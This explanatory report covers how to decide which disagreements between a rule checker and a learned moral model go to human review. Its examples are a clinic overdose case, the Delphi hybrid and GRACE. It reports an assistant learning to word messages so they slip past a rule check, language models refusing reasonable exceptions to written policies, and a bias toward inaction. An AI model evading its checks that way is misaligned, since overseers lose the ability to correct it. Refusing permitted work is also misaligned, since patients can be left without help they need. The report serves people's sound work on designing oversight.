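# When Rule Checkers and Learned Moral Models Disagree: Deciding Which Cases Go to Human Review

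## What happens when a rule checker and a learned moral model disagree

Some AI systems check a proposed action twice before carrying it out. The constraint module, or rule checker, tests the action against explicitly written rules. The learned moral model, which is trained on human judgments, estimates whether the action is acceptable. When the two disagree, one way to resolve this is to stop and ask a person. People can review only so many cases, so the designer has to decide in advance which disagreements to send them.

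Suppose a patient writes to a clinic that they have taken twice the prescribed dose of an opioid painkiller and feel drowsy. The clinic's automated assistant drafts a message to the patient's caregiver, a relative who lives in the same house. The constraint module forbids the message because the clinic has a rule against sharing patient information without consent, and the patient's file contains no consent form for this relative. The learned moral model gives the opposite verdict, that a caregiver should be told about a dangerous dose.

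The clinic's rule is stricter than US law because it leaves out an exception in HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that health care providers may give necessary information to anyone in a position to prevent or lessen such a threat, including caregivers, without the patient's permission. HHS guidance on opioids gives an example close to this case, in which a doctor tells family or caregivers about a patient's overdose. But the exception requires a health professional to judge how serious the threat is, and the model's verdict doesn't meet that requirement because a messaging assistant is not a health professional.

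### Why designers combine the two

The clinic's constraint module checks whether the message contains health information, whether the recipient is someone other than the patient, and whether the file contains a consent form for that recipient. Anyone at the clinic can read the rule, change it, and trace a verdict back to it. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that engineers can also verify such systems more easily than learned ones, because they can use long-established methods for checking symbolic programs.

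Rules handle exceptions poorly. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that a rule meant to be applied strictly needs an amendment for every exception, and so becomes extremely long. The clinic could add "unless there is a serious and imminent threat" to its rule, but something would then have to judge from a patient's free text whether "I took two and feel a bit sleepy" is such a threat. Looking up a consent form would not settle that question.

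Learned models are much better at this. The best-known one built for the purpose is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the human labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general language model from 2023. Its verdicts also change with small changes of context, without anyone having to write a rule for each case. For example, it labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

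A learned model also picks up any biases in the judgments it is trained on. Delphi's training judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular basic human right. It failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of all cases, but in about 6% of those about socioeconomic groups, such as poor or homeless people. It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive. If a clinic's model had a similar bias, it might judge a poor patient's caregiver differently from a rich patient's, and nobody could trace the difference to a line of code.

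A clinic today might well use a general language model instead of a purpose-built one. These models respond to moral context, but not quite as people do. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 of them dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. They then reworded each dilemma to spell out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describe the suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with someone close. Nearly all the models shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most shifted furthest when the rewording stressed consequences, whereas the 132 people in a small survey shifted furthest when it stressed a close relationship. A model that agreed with people on the plain dilemmas did not necessarily shift with them when the context changed. Testing a model only on plain cases would therefore not show the clinic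 how the caregiver being family affects the model's judgment.

A model can also lean toward doing nothing. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) presented each of 218 dilemmas in two versions. In one version, something happens only if the decision-maker starts it; in the other, it happens unless the decision-maker stops it. Answering "no" to both favors inaction itself, because the two answers lead to opposite results. The eight models did this in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. The dilemmas were deliberately contentious, and on a random sample the average rate was a little over half as high. A model with this bias might advise the clinic against sending the caregiver a message, and also against cancelling the same message if it were already queued.

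### A short history of hybrid designs

The idea of combining rules and learning is older than language models. In 2005 Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach divided approaches to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, into three kinds. Top-down designs start from an ethical theory or a set of rules, bottom-up designs learn from examples, and hybrids do some of both. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), which is about a program that matches kidney donors with patients, expresses the hope that in a hybrid, principles will let a machine justify its decisions in terms people understand, and learning will let it handle complicated particular cases.

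Researchers were slow to build hybrid systems. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) wrote that they knew of no implemented hybrid, but suggested how one might work. For instance, a fixed policy could govern decisions that might lead to a death, while preferences learned from the owner governed decisions about the owner's autonomy. Three years later, Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines and classed fewer than a quarter as hybrids, with no sign that the number was rising.

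If decisions are divided between the two parts, as Charisi and colleagues proposed, the parts never judge the same case and so never disagree. This does not help the clinic much, because the dangerous dose may be fatal and also concerns the patient's autonomy, so someone would have to decide which category it belongs to. Tolmeijer and colleagues asked what should happen when the parts of a hybrid conflict, in their case parts built on different ethical theories, but left the question open.

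Brophy (2025) argues in *Black Box Deployed* that putting rules in charge of a language model may produce unresolvable conflicts or superficial compliance. The second seems more serious here. An assistant that learns from its rejected drafts could start writing "please look in on your mother tonight", which contains no health information by the rule's test but still reveals a good deal about the mother's health. A separate moral model that reads the same draft may catch this, which is some reason to keep the two checks separate and take their disagreements seriously.

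### The four combinations of verdicts

Each of the two modules can return either of two verdicts, so every proposed message falls into one of four groups. For a clinic that lets the rule decide, the last column of the table gives the default action, which is what the system does if no person reviews the case.

| Constraint module | Learned moral model | Example from the clinic | Default action if the rule decides |
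|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Permits | An appointment reminder to the patient | Send |
| Forbids | Forbids | Test results to an employer who asks for them | Withhold |
| Forbids | Permits | The dangerous dose, to a caregiver with no consent form | Withhold |
| Permits | Objects | A health update to a former partner whom an old consent form still names, though the patient has since written of being afraid of that person | Send |

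The third and fourth rows carry opposite risks. When only the rule checker forbids a message, the likely problem is an exception that nobody wrote down, and the harm comes from not sending the message. If only the learned model flags it, there is likely a danger that no rule covers, and sending the message causes the harm. The model could equally be wrong in either row, so the clinic cannot tell from the disagreement alone which module is right.

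Agreement does not prove safety either, because both modules can make the same mistake (a shared error). Suppose a patient withdraws consent by telephone and nobody updates the file. The form on file still satisfies the rule, the model classifies the message as acceptable, and the message goes out. Both modules can also wrongly block a message. According to *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), off-the-shelf language models overwhelmingly refuse to make exceptions to written policies, even where people would make them. If the clinic used such a model and included the consent policy in its prompt, the model might well block the dangerous-dose message, as the rule does. The caregiver would not get the message, and there would be no disagreement to raise an alarm. In the same study, further training on human decisions brought the models closer to people's judgment, in some cases with only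 50 examples, provided that the examples included the reasons for the decisions.

### Three ways to settle a disagreement

The clinic can follow the rule checker whenever it and the moral model disagree. The clinic's behavior is then predictable and easy to defend in an audit, but the caregiver does not learn about the dose. The moral model's verdict also never changes the outcome, so the clinic seems to have little reason to pay for the model.

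The clinic can instead let the model override the consent rule. The caregiver then hears about the dose, but the clinic can no longer promise patients that the rule will hold. The result also depends on the model's biases and, if Sauter and Schirmer's results carry over, on how vividly the patient describes the symptoms.

Many systems outside ethics resolve disagreements by taking the stricter verdict, whichever module it comes from. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple rules with language models, reports figures from a hackathon project that paid invoices. Of 300 synthetic invoices that should not have been paid, the language model alone paid 178, the coded checks alone let through 89, and the strict combination paid none. The combination held up 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held up 2. On an earlier blind test,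 run before the team added more checks, the combination let through 29 of 600. That result is probably a fairer guide to how it would perform on new cases.

That works because delaying a good payment does little harm and releasing a fraudulent one does a lot. Handschuh and colleagues advise against the method where the stricter outcome is harmful, such as when an emergency call is withheld. The same applies to the clinic, where withholding is the stricter choice about the dangerous dose and the one that could kill the patient.

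The remaining option is to let a person decide. A nurse who receives the case can exercise the professional judgment that HIPAA calls for. The nurse can also find out whether the patient is still awake or minds the relative knowing, which neither module can do. HHS guidance lets professionals share relevant information with a caregiver when the patient agrees or does not object, so a phone call might resolve the conflict. But nurses are few and calls take time.

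### Why escalating everything fails, and escalating nothing too

The obvious policy is to send every disagreement to a person. The resulting workload depends on how often the modules disagree, and one of the few published counts comes from a support desk for supercomputer users. *AskALCF* (2026) compared a tree of rules with an AI judge at identifying the causes of problems in support conversations, and found that they differed on 354 of 2,169 turns, or 16.3%. These were not moral verdicts, and there were more than two possible answers, so the rate in a clinic could be quite different. If the same rate held for a clinic that sends 2,000 messages a day, its escalation rate, the share of all cases sent to people, would be 16.3%. Its review volume, the number of cases sent to people in a given period, would be about 326 a day. At three minutes each, those reviews would take more than 16 hours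 of a nurse's time daily, before counting any effect of fatigue on the nurse's care.

Most of those reviews would probably change nothing. If the nurse overrode the default action in, say, one disagreement out of twenty, about 310 of the 326 reviews would leave it in place. The default action also stays in force while the dangerous dose is in the queue, so a long queue can do the same damage as no review.

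Escalating nothing takes no nurse's time but leaves the other 16 cases wrong. Each is a missed conflict, meaning a disagreement that the system did not escalate although a reviewer would have changed the default action. Missed conflicts can do harm even under a cautious default, such as never sending when in doubt, because a caregiver may not get a message they should have received. Tolmeijer and colleagues make a similar point about machines in general, that deciding not to act is also a moral decision.

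Whether a case counts as a missed conflict depends on what a reviewer would have done, not on what was morally right. The definition has to rely on reviewers because ethicists disagree about hard cases and there is no agreed set of correct answers. As a result, two clinics with different nurses could count different numbers of missed conflicts in identical messages. Neither policy catches errors that the rule checker and the model share, because both policies send a case to review only when the two disagree.

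### Where the evidence comes from

Few published systems combine a rule module with a moral model and also measure what happens when cases go to people. The work on Delphi, on context and on omission bias shows how learned moral verdicts go wrong, but it does not measure referral to human reviewers. The Delphi team also built a version that adds symbolic rules. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with an explicit moral module and a "Moral Advisor", who may be human, but leaves its empirical evaluation to later work.

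Most numbers on thresholds, disagreement and reviewers' workload, including the invoice and support-desk figures, come from other fields: content moderation, language models that judge other models' output, and guards that screen what AI agents do. Even in those fields, the handover to a person is poorly measured, and Handschuh and colleagues have only a demonstration run for theirs. These results transfer best where they concern mechanics, such as how the queue grows when the trigger loosens. They transfer less well where they assume a correct answer, because two good nurses may disagree about whether to tell the caregiver, while an invoice is either fraudulent or not.

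### What the designer can adjust

The escalation trigger is the test that decides whether a case goes to a person. It lets a system escalate some cases rather than all or none, and the designer controls it through three settings.

- The confidence threshold is the confidence below which the system escalates a case, where confidence means the probability that a module assigns to its own verdict being right.
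- The stakes weight is a number for how bad an error in this case would be, relative to the cost of one review, so a double dose of an opioid gets a far larger weight than a misdirected appointment reminder.
- The disagreement margin is how far apart the two modules' scores must be before the system escalates a case.

The margin assumes that there are two scores to compare, and the clinic's consent rule returns only yes or no.

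## How to measure disagreement between the two modules

A learned moral model can return a score, such as a probability of 0.8 that an action is acceptable. To measure how far that score is from the consent rule's yes or no, someone first has to assign a number to "forbids". Sometimes one of the modules returns nothing to compare. A system can record five signals for each case.

| Signal | What the system looks at | Example from the clinic |
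|---|---|---|
| Opposite verdicts | The two yes-or-no answers | The rule forbids the dangerous-dose message and the model permits it |
| Distance between scores | The model's score and a score for the rule | The model gives the forbidden message 0.95, or only 0.55 |
| Doubt about whether a rule applies | How sure the system is that the rule's conditions hold | "Please look in on your mother tonight" may or may not count as health information |
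| Conflict between rules | Two rules that apply at once, with no priority between them | One rule protects patient information and another requires staff to report a danger to life |
| No verdict | Whether each module returned a usable answer | The rule checker runs out of time on a long message |

### Opposite verdicts

The simplest measure converts the model's score to a yes or no and compares it with the rule checker's answer. It doesn't require a score from the rule checker. The disagreement rate is the share of cases where the two answers differ, such as the 16.3% from the supercomputer support desk.

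This measure throws away a lot of information. Suppose the rule forbids a message and the model's cut-off is 0.5. A score of 0.49 counts as agreement and 0.51 as disagreement, while 0.99 counts the same as 0.51. A patient who describes the same symptoms a little more vividly could move the case across the cut-off.

The rate also depends on how the designer groups the model's answers. Delphi sorts actions into good, bad and discretionary, meaning the choice is up to the individual. Jiang and colleagues merge good and discretionary for some of their scoring because the boundary between them is not always clear. If the clinic does the same, a message that the rule forbids and the model calls discretionary counts as a disagreement, but not if the clinic treats "discretionary" as no opinion. Two teams that group the answers differently could report different disagreement rates for the same messages,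 so the clinic should choose a grouping before it counts disagreements.

### Distance between scores

The usual workaround is to write "forbids" as 0 and "permits" as 1 and take the distance to the model's score. If the rule forbids a message, a model score of 0.95 gives a distance of 0.95, and a score of 0.55 gives a distance of 0.55. This at least separates strong disagreement from weak disagreement.

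But for a forbidden message, the distance equals the model's score. The rule supplies only a verdict, which the calculation treats as certain. The model's score can also be ambiguous. A score of 0.9 could mean a 90% probability that most people would approve, or that a predicted 90% of people would approve. Under either reading, the score is useful only if the model is well calibrated.

A more informative distance requires a rule module that scores how strongly its rules count against an action. The hybrid version of Delphi nearly has one.

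### How the Delphi hybrid combines rules and judgments

Jiang and colleagues built the hybrid because Delphi sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make, for example on the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, whose "common morality" tries to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people already use. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses the same ten rules to label moral dilemmas and lists "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do not break your promises" among them. Jiang and colleagues don't endorse Gert's theory in particular and note that other rule sets would also work, so a clinic could in principle use its own policies instead.

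For an event such as "shooting a bear to save your child", the system works as follows.

1. It splits the sentence into a main event ("shooting a bear") and a secondary one ("save your child"). A language model, GPT-3, also writes paraphrases, and a filter removes those that change the meaning.
2. Delphi judges the whole sentence, each paraphrase and each part as positive, neutral or negative.
3. COMET, a model trained on 1.33 million pieces of commonsense knowledge, generates likely causes, effects and intentions. The system counts morally loaded terms in COMET's output and applies the written rules to the counts. One such rule returns "neutral" if the event implies protecting a life more strongly than it implies killing.
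4. Each judgment, whether from Delphi or from a rule, becomes a node in a graph. An edge joins two nodes that are logically inconsistent, for instance because they contradict each other.
5. An optimiser chooses which nodes to keep, favouring a large and consistent set.
6. The majority verdict among the remaining nodes becomes the system's answer.

The optimiser maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} x_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j .$$

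Here $x_i$ is 1 if the optimiser keeps node $i$ and 0 if it drops it, $w_i$ is the node's weight, and $E$ is the set of contradictory pairs. The variable $x_{ij}$ is also 0 or 1, and the inequality allows it to be 1 only if at least one node in the pair is dropped. The score for a set of nodes is therefore the sum of their weights, plus one for each contradictory pair that the set does not fully contain. Based on results on development data, the team used a weight of 3 for Delphi's judgments of the event and its paraphrases, 1 for Delphi's judgments of sub-events, and 1 for each rule node.

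The objective penalizes contradictions but doesn't forbid them. Dropping a node of weight 3 loses three points and gains one point for each remaining node that contradicts it, so it raises the score only when more than three do. If Delphi labels an event acceptable but labels one paraphrase of it wrong, both labels can count in the final vote.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than plain Delphi on adversarial cases, which were morally charged queries from public demo users that were difficult for Delphi. It was 2.0% less accurate on a sample from Delphi's ordinary test set. The hybrid also adds paraphrases and sub-events, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. Still, the results are some reason not to assume that the rule side is right whenever the two modules disagree.

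### Turning the objective into a disagreement score

The hybrid resolves conflicts internally and returns one verdict. Jiang and colleagues point out that the graph can serve as the output when nobody needs a single judgment, and a reviewer could use it to see which judgments conflict. The graph could also be used to calculate a disagreement score. The score below is original to this report, and Jiang and colleagues neither propose nor test it.

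Each verdict's score is the highest total that the objective gives to any set of nodes that all support that verdict. The gap between the two scores shows how close the decision was.

Suppose Delphi approves of the dangerous-dose message and of one paraphrase, which gives two model nodes of weight 3. One rule node of weight 1 forbids the message and so contradicts both model nodes, which makes two contradictory pairs. If five rule nodes forbid the message, there are ten contradictory pairs.

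| | One rule node | Five rule nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the model's nodes | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Keep only the rule nodes | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Keep everything | 7 + 0 = 7 | 11 + 0 = 11 |
| Gap between the two verdicts | 5 | 1 |

The model wins both times, but only narrowly against five rule nodes. Both sides get the same points for contradictory pairs, so those points cancel, and the model's lead with $m$ model nodes and $r$ rule nodes is $3m - r$. Six rule nodes would produce a tie, and with seven the rules would win.

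A small gap here means a close decision, whereas a large distance between scores means strong disagreement. The two measures can also rank cases differently. When a single rule node forbids the message, the gap of 5 seems large enough to skip review, even though the model's verdict has overridden the clinic's consent policy. A designer who escalated only small gaps would never send that case to a nurse. The gap therefore works better alongside the check for opposite verdicts than in place of it. The disagreement margin determines how small a gap should trigger a review.

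The gap also depends heavily on the weights. If every node had a weight of 1, the gap would fall from 5 to 1 in the first case, and the rules would win by 3 in the second. Jiang and colleagues chose their weights to get the final verdict right, which doesn't guarantee that the resulting gaps are meaningful.

The five rule nodes may also represent fewer than five rules. In the hybrid, one principle such as "do not kill" can produce several nodes, because the team implemented it in several ways and applied it both to the whole event and to its parts. A programmer who wrote five checks for the same consent policy would shrink the gap from 5 to 1 without adding any moral consideration. Paraphrases widen the gap, since each one that Delphi approves of adds 3. One possible fix is to have all the nodes for one principle share a single unit of weight, which would restore the gap of 5 in the example.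 Dividing the gap by the total weight of the nodes would make short and long messages easier to compare.

An easy first test uses data from Jiang and colleagues, who had five people judge each adversarial case and separated the cases on which all five agreed from the rest. If the gap measures anything useful, it should tend to be smaller where people disagreed.

### Doubt about whether a rule applies

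Even the written rules in the Delphi hybrid depend on a learned model, because they act on what COMET infers from the text. Many rule checkers that look purely mechanical also depend on one. For the clinic's consent rule, for example, a database lookup can check whether the file contains a consent form for the recipient, but deciding whether a sentence contains health information requires a judgment about language. A designer would probably use a learned classifier for that.

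Suppose the classifier estimates a 0.8 probability that a draft contains health information. The family shares a telephone, and the system estimates a 0.7 probability that someone other than the patient will read the message. There is no consent form. If the two uncertain conditions are independent, the rule applies with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they aren't, the probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. A checker that rounds each condition to "yes" returns only "forbids", so anyone using the result can't tell that the rule was just slightly more likely than not to apply.

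This probability could serve as the rule's missing score. The chance that the rule does not forbid the message is 0.44, so if the model gives the message 0.95, the distance is 0.51 instead of 0.95. The smaller distance accounts for the system's uncertainty about the facts, but it doesn't mean the message is safer to send. It seems wiser to record that uncertainty as a separate signal than to fold it into the distance.

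At least one commercial product reports this kind of doubt. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker that uses several language models to translate a text into the variables of a written policy, then tests the result with formal logic. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, each translation gets a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold that the customer sets, the checker reports that the translation is ambiguous and gives no verdict of valid or invalid. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* explains that a lower threshold lets through translations on which the models agree less. *SymDiag* (2026), a method for finding errors in language models' reasoning, translates each text into logic twice, independently, and treats a large divergence as a sign that the text is ambiguous or that a translation has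 failed. Agreement between translators is only indirect evidence that a translation is correct, since they can all misread a sentence in the same way.

Sometimes the ambiguity is in the rule. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas and catalogued recurring ambiguities, including one in the word "if". Suppose the clinic's policy reads "staff may inform a relative if the patient has signed a consent form". On one reading, a form is enough to permit the message, and the policy doesn't cover patients without one. On the other, the form is required, and only this reading forbids the dangerous-dose message. A classifier's confidence about the message doesn't reveal this ambiguity, so someone has to notice it and choose a reading.

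Measures of doubt also cover only the conditions in the rule. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The checker might find the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The clinic has the same problem with the former partner still named on an old consent form, because no condition in its rule refers to the patient's fear.

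### Rules that conflict, with no priority between them

A rule checker can also assign high confidence to two rules applying and still give no answer, because the rules require incompatible actions. This can happen in GRACE, a design by Jahn and colleagues with an explicit moral module. The moral module determines which types of action are permissible. A separate decision-making module, which contains the AI agent, chooses a concrete action of a permitted type, and a guard blocks the action if it is not of that type.

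The worked example is a hypothetical AI therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It should protect sensitive data, and it should follow the patient's explicit wishes, which take priority over data protection. A patient then writes that they are going to a park and intend to hurt themselves. Alerting anyone would disclose the patient's location, which the data rule protects, so the assistant does nothing. The Moral Advisor, who may be a human overseer, then says that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above data protection, the only rule that had applied.

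Later the patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. The duty to report now outranks data protection, as intended. But nobody has ranked the duty to report against the patient's wishes, because no earlier case had involved both. The moral module therefore passes on both options as permissible, and the agent's decision-making module picks one. It may consider its therapeutic goal, how real the risk is, and whether an intervention is likely to succeed. It decides to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

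No person takes part in that decision. The advisor gives feedback only after the assistant has acted, too late to prevent a wrong choice. Jahn and colleagues mention in a footnote that a more advanced version might have the advisor resolve conflicts between components about how to interpret the norms. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a governance design for AI agents, sends such cases to a person. When the agent is genuinely uncertain whether an action is permissible, it stops and passes on the intended action, the rules involved and its reasoning.

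A system like GRACE can detect the conflict easily by checking whether two rules apply, whether any available action would satisfy both, and whether the priority order ranks one above the other. The priority order does not rank two applications of the same rule against each other. A patient might ask the clinic on Monday to keep a daughter informed and on Tuesday to tell the family nothing. Both requests fall under the rule about following the patient's wishes, and the rule does not determine which one takes priority.

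A system that checks only for opposite verdicts would miss all of this, because a rule module that permits two incompatible actions has not contradicted the moral model. How often such conflicts occur in practice is unknown. Neither the GRACE paper nor the Delphi paper tests an escalation trigger, so there is no figure for how often a reviewer would have changed the outcome.

### Cases with no verdict

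Either module can fail to answer. The AWS checker has separate results for inputs too complex to process in time, text it could not translate into the policy's variables, and policies that contradict themselves. *FOL-Proof* (2026), a method for checking whether a logical formula matches an English sentence, returns one result when it has searched every interpretation it supports and found no match, and another when the search was inconclusive. Only the first is evidence against the formula. On the learned side, a language model may refuse to judge a case or return text that the program cannot read. Delphi's free-text answers can also be hard for a program to read. Jiang and colleagues mapped about 1,000 phrases to a positive or negative verdict, but these covered only about 98% of the labels in their data.

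It is dangerous to treat a missing verdict as an ordinary one. If the clinic's software treats a timeout as "no violation found" and the moral model approves the message, the log shows agreement even though only the moral model has examined the message. The AWS checker returns findings and does not block anything itself, so its customers decide how to treat a missing verdict.

Brunello and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on what to do with such cases, though they studied logic, not ethics. They found that about 42% of the formulas in each of their two datasets were wrong. To save reviewers' time, they had a language model judge each formula as "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (the sentence was ambiguous or the model was uncertain), and propose a replacement unless the answer was "yes". They then measured how often the resulting formula was right, averaged over three models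 and three datasets: the original two and a control set that was already correct.

| Judge's answer | Share of resulting formulas that were right | Place in the review queue |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | About 54% | Reviewed first |
| "?" | 28.3% | Next |
| "No" | 51.4% | After the "?" cases |
| "Yes" | 93.3% | Last |

Uncertainty was thus a stronger warning than an outright objection. The unreadable outputs go first despite their 54% accuracy. That figure is of little use to a reviewer, because in those cases the system kept the original formula, which happened to be right about half the time.

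With the best of the three models, reviewing entries in this order brought one dataset to 90% accuracy after about 20% of its entries, and the other after about 5%. In random order, a reviewer would have had to check 76% of the original entries in either dataset. Brunello and colleagues obtained these figures by simulating a perfect reviewer. Their two real annotators at first disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of entries in one dataset and 7% in the other. Nurses judging disclosures to relatives might well disagree more often.

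The order may be different in the clinic. The "no" cases did better partly because the judge had already proposed a correction, and a moral model that objects to a message does not usually supply a better one. Keeping missing and uncertain verdicts in separate groups, and checking how often each group is wrong, probably does carry over.

A "?" is informative only when the model uses it sparingly. With the best model, two kinds of prompts that encouraged doubt produced a significantly worse review order than neutral prompts. One kind told the model to answer "?" whenever it had doubts, and the other told it to assume the formula was wrong until it had failed to find a flaw.

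A nurse also doesn't need to review every missing verdict. If the rule checker went down for an hour at a clinic that sends 200 messages an hour, reviewing every missing verdict first would put 200 routine cases ahead of the dangerous dose. Brunello and colleagues let their models retry with a higher limit on output length, and a clinic could retry after a timeout. AWS recommends that the application ask the user to clarify ambiguous text. For example, a patient who writes "I took two" can often specify what they took.

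## Which kinds of disagreement call for a human

Asking the patient what "I took two" means can settle a disagreement without using a nurse's time, but only if the disagreement comes from a missing fact. If it comes from a consent rule that lacks an exception for emergencies, the patient's answer won't resolve it. The two cases look identical in the log, with "forbids" from the rule checker and 0.95 from the moral model, so the clinic has to find the cause before it can choose a remedy.

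The table lists five causes, roughly in the order a system could check for them, starting with the checks that take the least effort. Nobody has tested this proposed order as a whole.

| Cause | How to check for it | Cheaper remedy | What a reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misread the facts | Re-read the message, look up the records, and see whether either verdict changes | Correct the input or ask the patient | A phone call, which may bring out what the text omits |
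| The rule's wording is ambiguous | Have two different models apply the written rule | Rewrite the rule once | A ruling on what the rule should mean |
| The learned model is biased or out of its depth | Change a detail that shouldn't matter, and look for similar cases in the training data | Rephrase the input or retrain the model | A separate judgment of the case |
| The rule lacks an exception | Find out whether people mostly accept breaking the rule in such cases | Amend the rule | Authority to break the rule this time |
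| People disagree about the case | Ask several people about similar past cases | Set a policy for that type of case | Someone who answers for the decision |

Urgent cases can't wait while someone looks for the cause of the disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that waiting may show whether an AI agent needs help, but it also risks an irreversible action, so a warning has to come while recovery is still possible. The message with the dangerous dose should go to a nurse at once. The clinic can look for the cause afterwards and use it to decide how to handle the next such message.

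### Misread facts

Suppose the patient's doctor raised the dose to two tablets last week and the assistant read an older prescription. Then there is no overdose, and the moral model approved the message because its input was wrong. Looking up the current prescription ends the disagreement. The rule checker can also have wrong input, for example if someone filed the consent form under the caregiver's name.

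Whether to search the records or ask the patient depends on where the fact can be found. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, retrieval cannot settle what a user wants, and asking users for facts they may not know wastes a question. The patient may not know the strength of the tablets, but the prescription lists it. No record shows whether the patient minds the caregiver knowing today.

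The best question is the one whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty that matters for the decision, which isn't always the greatest uncertainty. The assistant may be least sure how drowsy the patient is, but learning that the patient is very drowsy wouldn't change the consent rule's verdict. The answer "Yes, tell my caregiver" could satisfy both modules, if the clinic accepts a written reply as consent. A drowsy patient may not reply, so a nurse should already have the case when the assistant sends the question.

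### Ambiguous wording

The clinic's policy may contain ambiguities besides the word "if." Suppose it also forbids telling "third parties" about a patient's health, and this caregiver collects the patient's prescriptions and keeps track of the tablets. Readers would disagree about whether the caregiver is a third party.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) used disagreement between models to find such gaps in content moderation. They gave language models from different vendors the same written definition of a category such as harassment. When the models disagreed about a conversation, an AI tool traced the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafted a change for a person to accept or modify. The resulting definitions include decision criteria, exclusions and worked examples, and the one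 for harassment is more than 300 lines long.

Five models using a one-paragraph definition each differed from a reference model on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations not used in the drafting. With the long definitions, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for the three strongest models. The largest drop was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000, for one model's labels of whether users intended to harass.

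People handled the long documents less well. On a separate benchmark, three human annotators did not all agree on the label for non-violent crime in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three language models. This supports having people decide what a rule means and letting software apply it in routine cases, though the models could still share a wrong reading.

The three leading models still had 191 disagreements with the long definitions. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous cases in which each model cited a different provision of the same document. A person could settle these cases only by applying a view from outside the document about how suspicious to be of the user.

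The clinic can't apply this method directly to its two modules because they answer different questions. It would need two models that both read the consent policy. If those two disagree about the caregiver, the policy's wording is probably unclear. If both return "forbidden" and the moral model still approves, clearer wording won't help, because the moral model's output conflicts with the rule itself.

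### When a decision follows the rules but differs from a person's

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), both Reddit employees, studied this second situation using more than 193,000 decisions that a model had proposed about Reddit posts. They gave a second model, the auditor, each post along with the rules, precedents and the proposed decision to remove or approve it. The auditor had to cite a rule and then judge whether the decision followed from the rules, rather than decide for itself what should happen to the post. They calculated two measures from its answers.

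- The defensibility index is the share of decisions that the rules support, either clearly or on a plausible reading.
- The ambiguity index is the share of decisions for which the rules could also have supported the opposite outcome.

In a random sample of about 26,900 decisions, the defensibility index was 92.3%, but the model's F1 score, which measures agreement with human moderators, was 45.7%, a gap of 46.6 percentage points. In another sample with more contested cases, the figures were 87.3% and 54.3%, a gap of 33 points.

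The size of the gap is hard to interpret. F1 combines the share of the model's removals that moderators also made with the share of moderators' removals that the model caught, so it ignores posts that both left up, while the defensibility index counts every decision. Some gap could therefore appear even if moderators always followed the written rules.

The model and the moderators differed on 6,760 cases in the contested sample. The auditor found support in the rules for the model's decision in 80.6% of them. In some of these cases the rules also allowed the moderator's decision, and in others the moderator had enforced an unwritten norm.

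The dangerous dose case shows the limit of the defensibility index. Withholding the message is defensible because the clinic's rule clearly requires it, but a nurse who phones the caregiver is acting on something the rule leaves out. If the clinic skipped review whenever the default action was defensible, the caregiver would never be informed.

The two indices are more useful for choosing a remedy. Low defensibility points to a faulty model, and high ambiguity points to vague rules. Of 270 Reddit communities, 65 had an average defensibility of 92.2% but an ambiguity of 23.0%, so retraining the model would do little for them. O'Herlihy and Català propose automating decisions only in communities with at least 90% defensibility and at most 15% ambiguity, and sending the rest to people. Applied to past data, this would have automated 78.6% of decisions and reduced the indefensible share among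 them from 5.66% to 2.72%. Sorting by community is coarse, however, because people would still review easy cases in communities with vague rules, while hard cases in communities with clear rules would get no human review.

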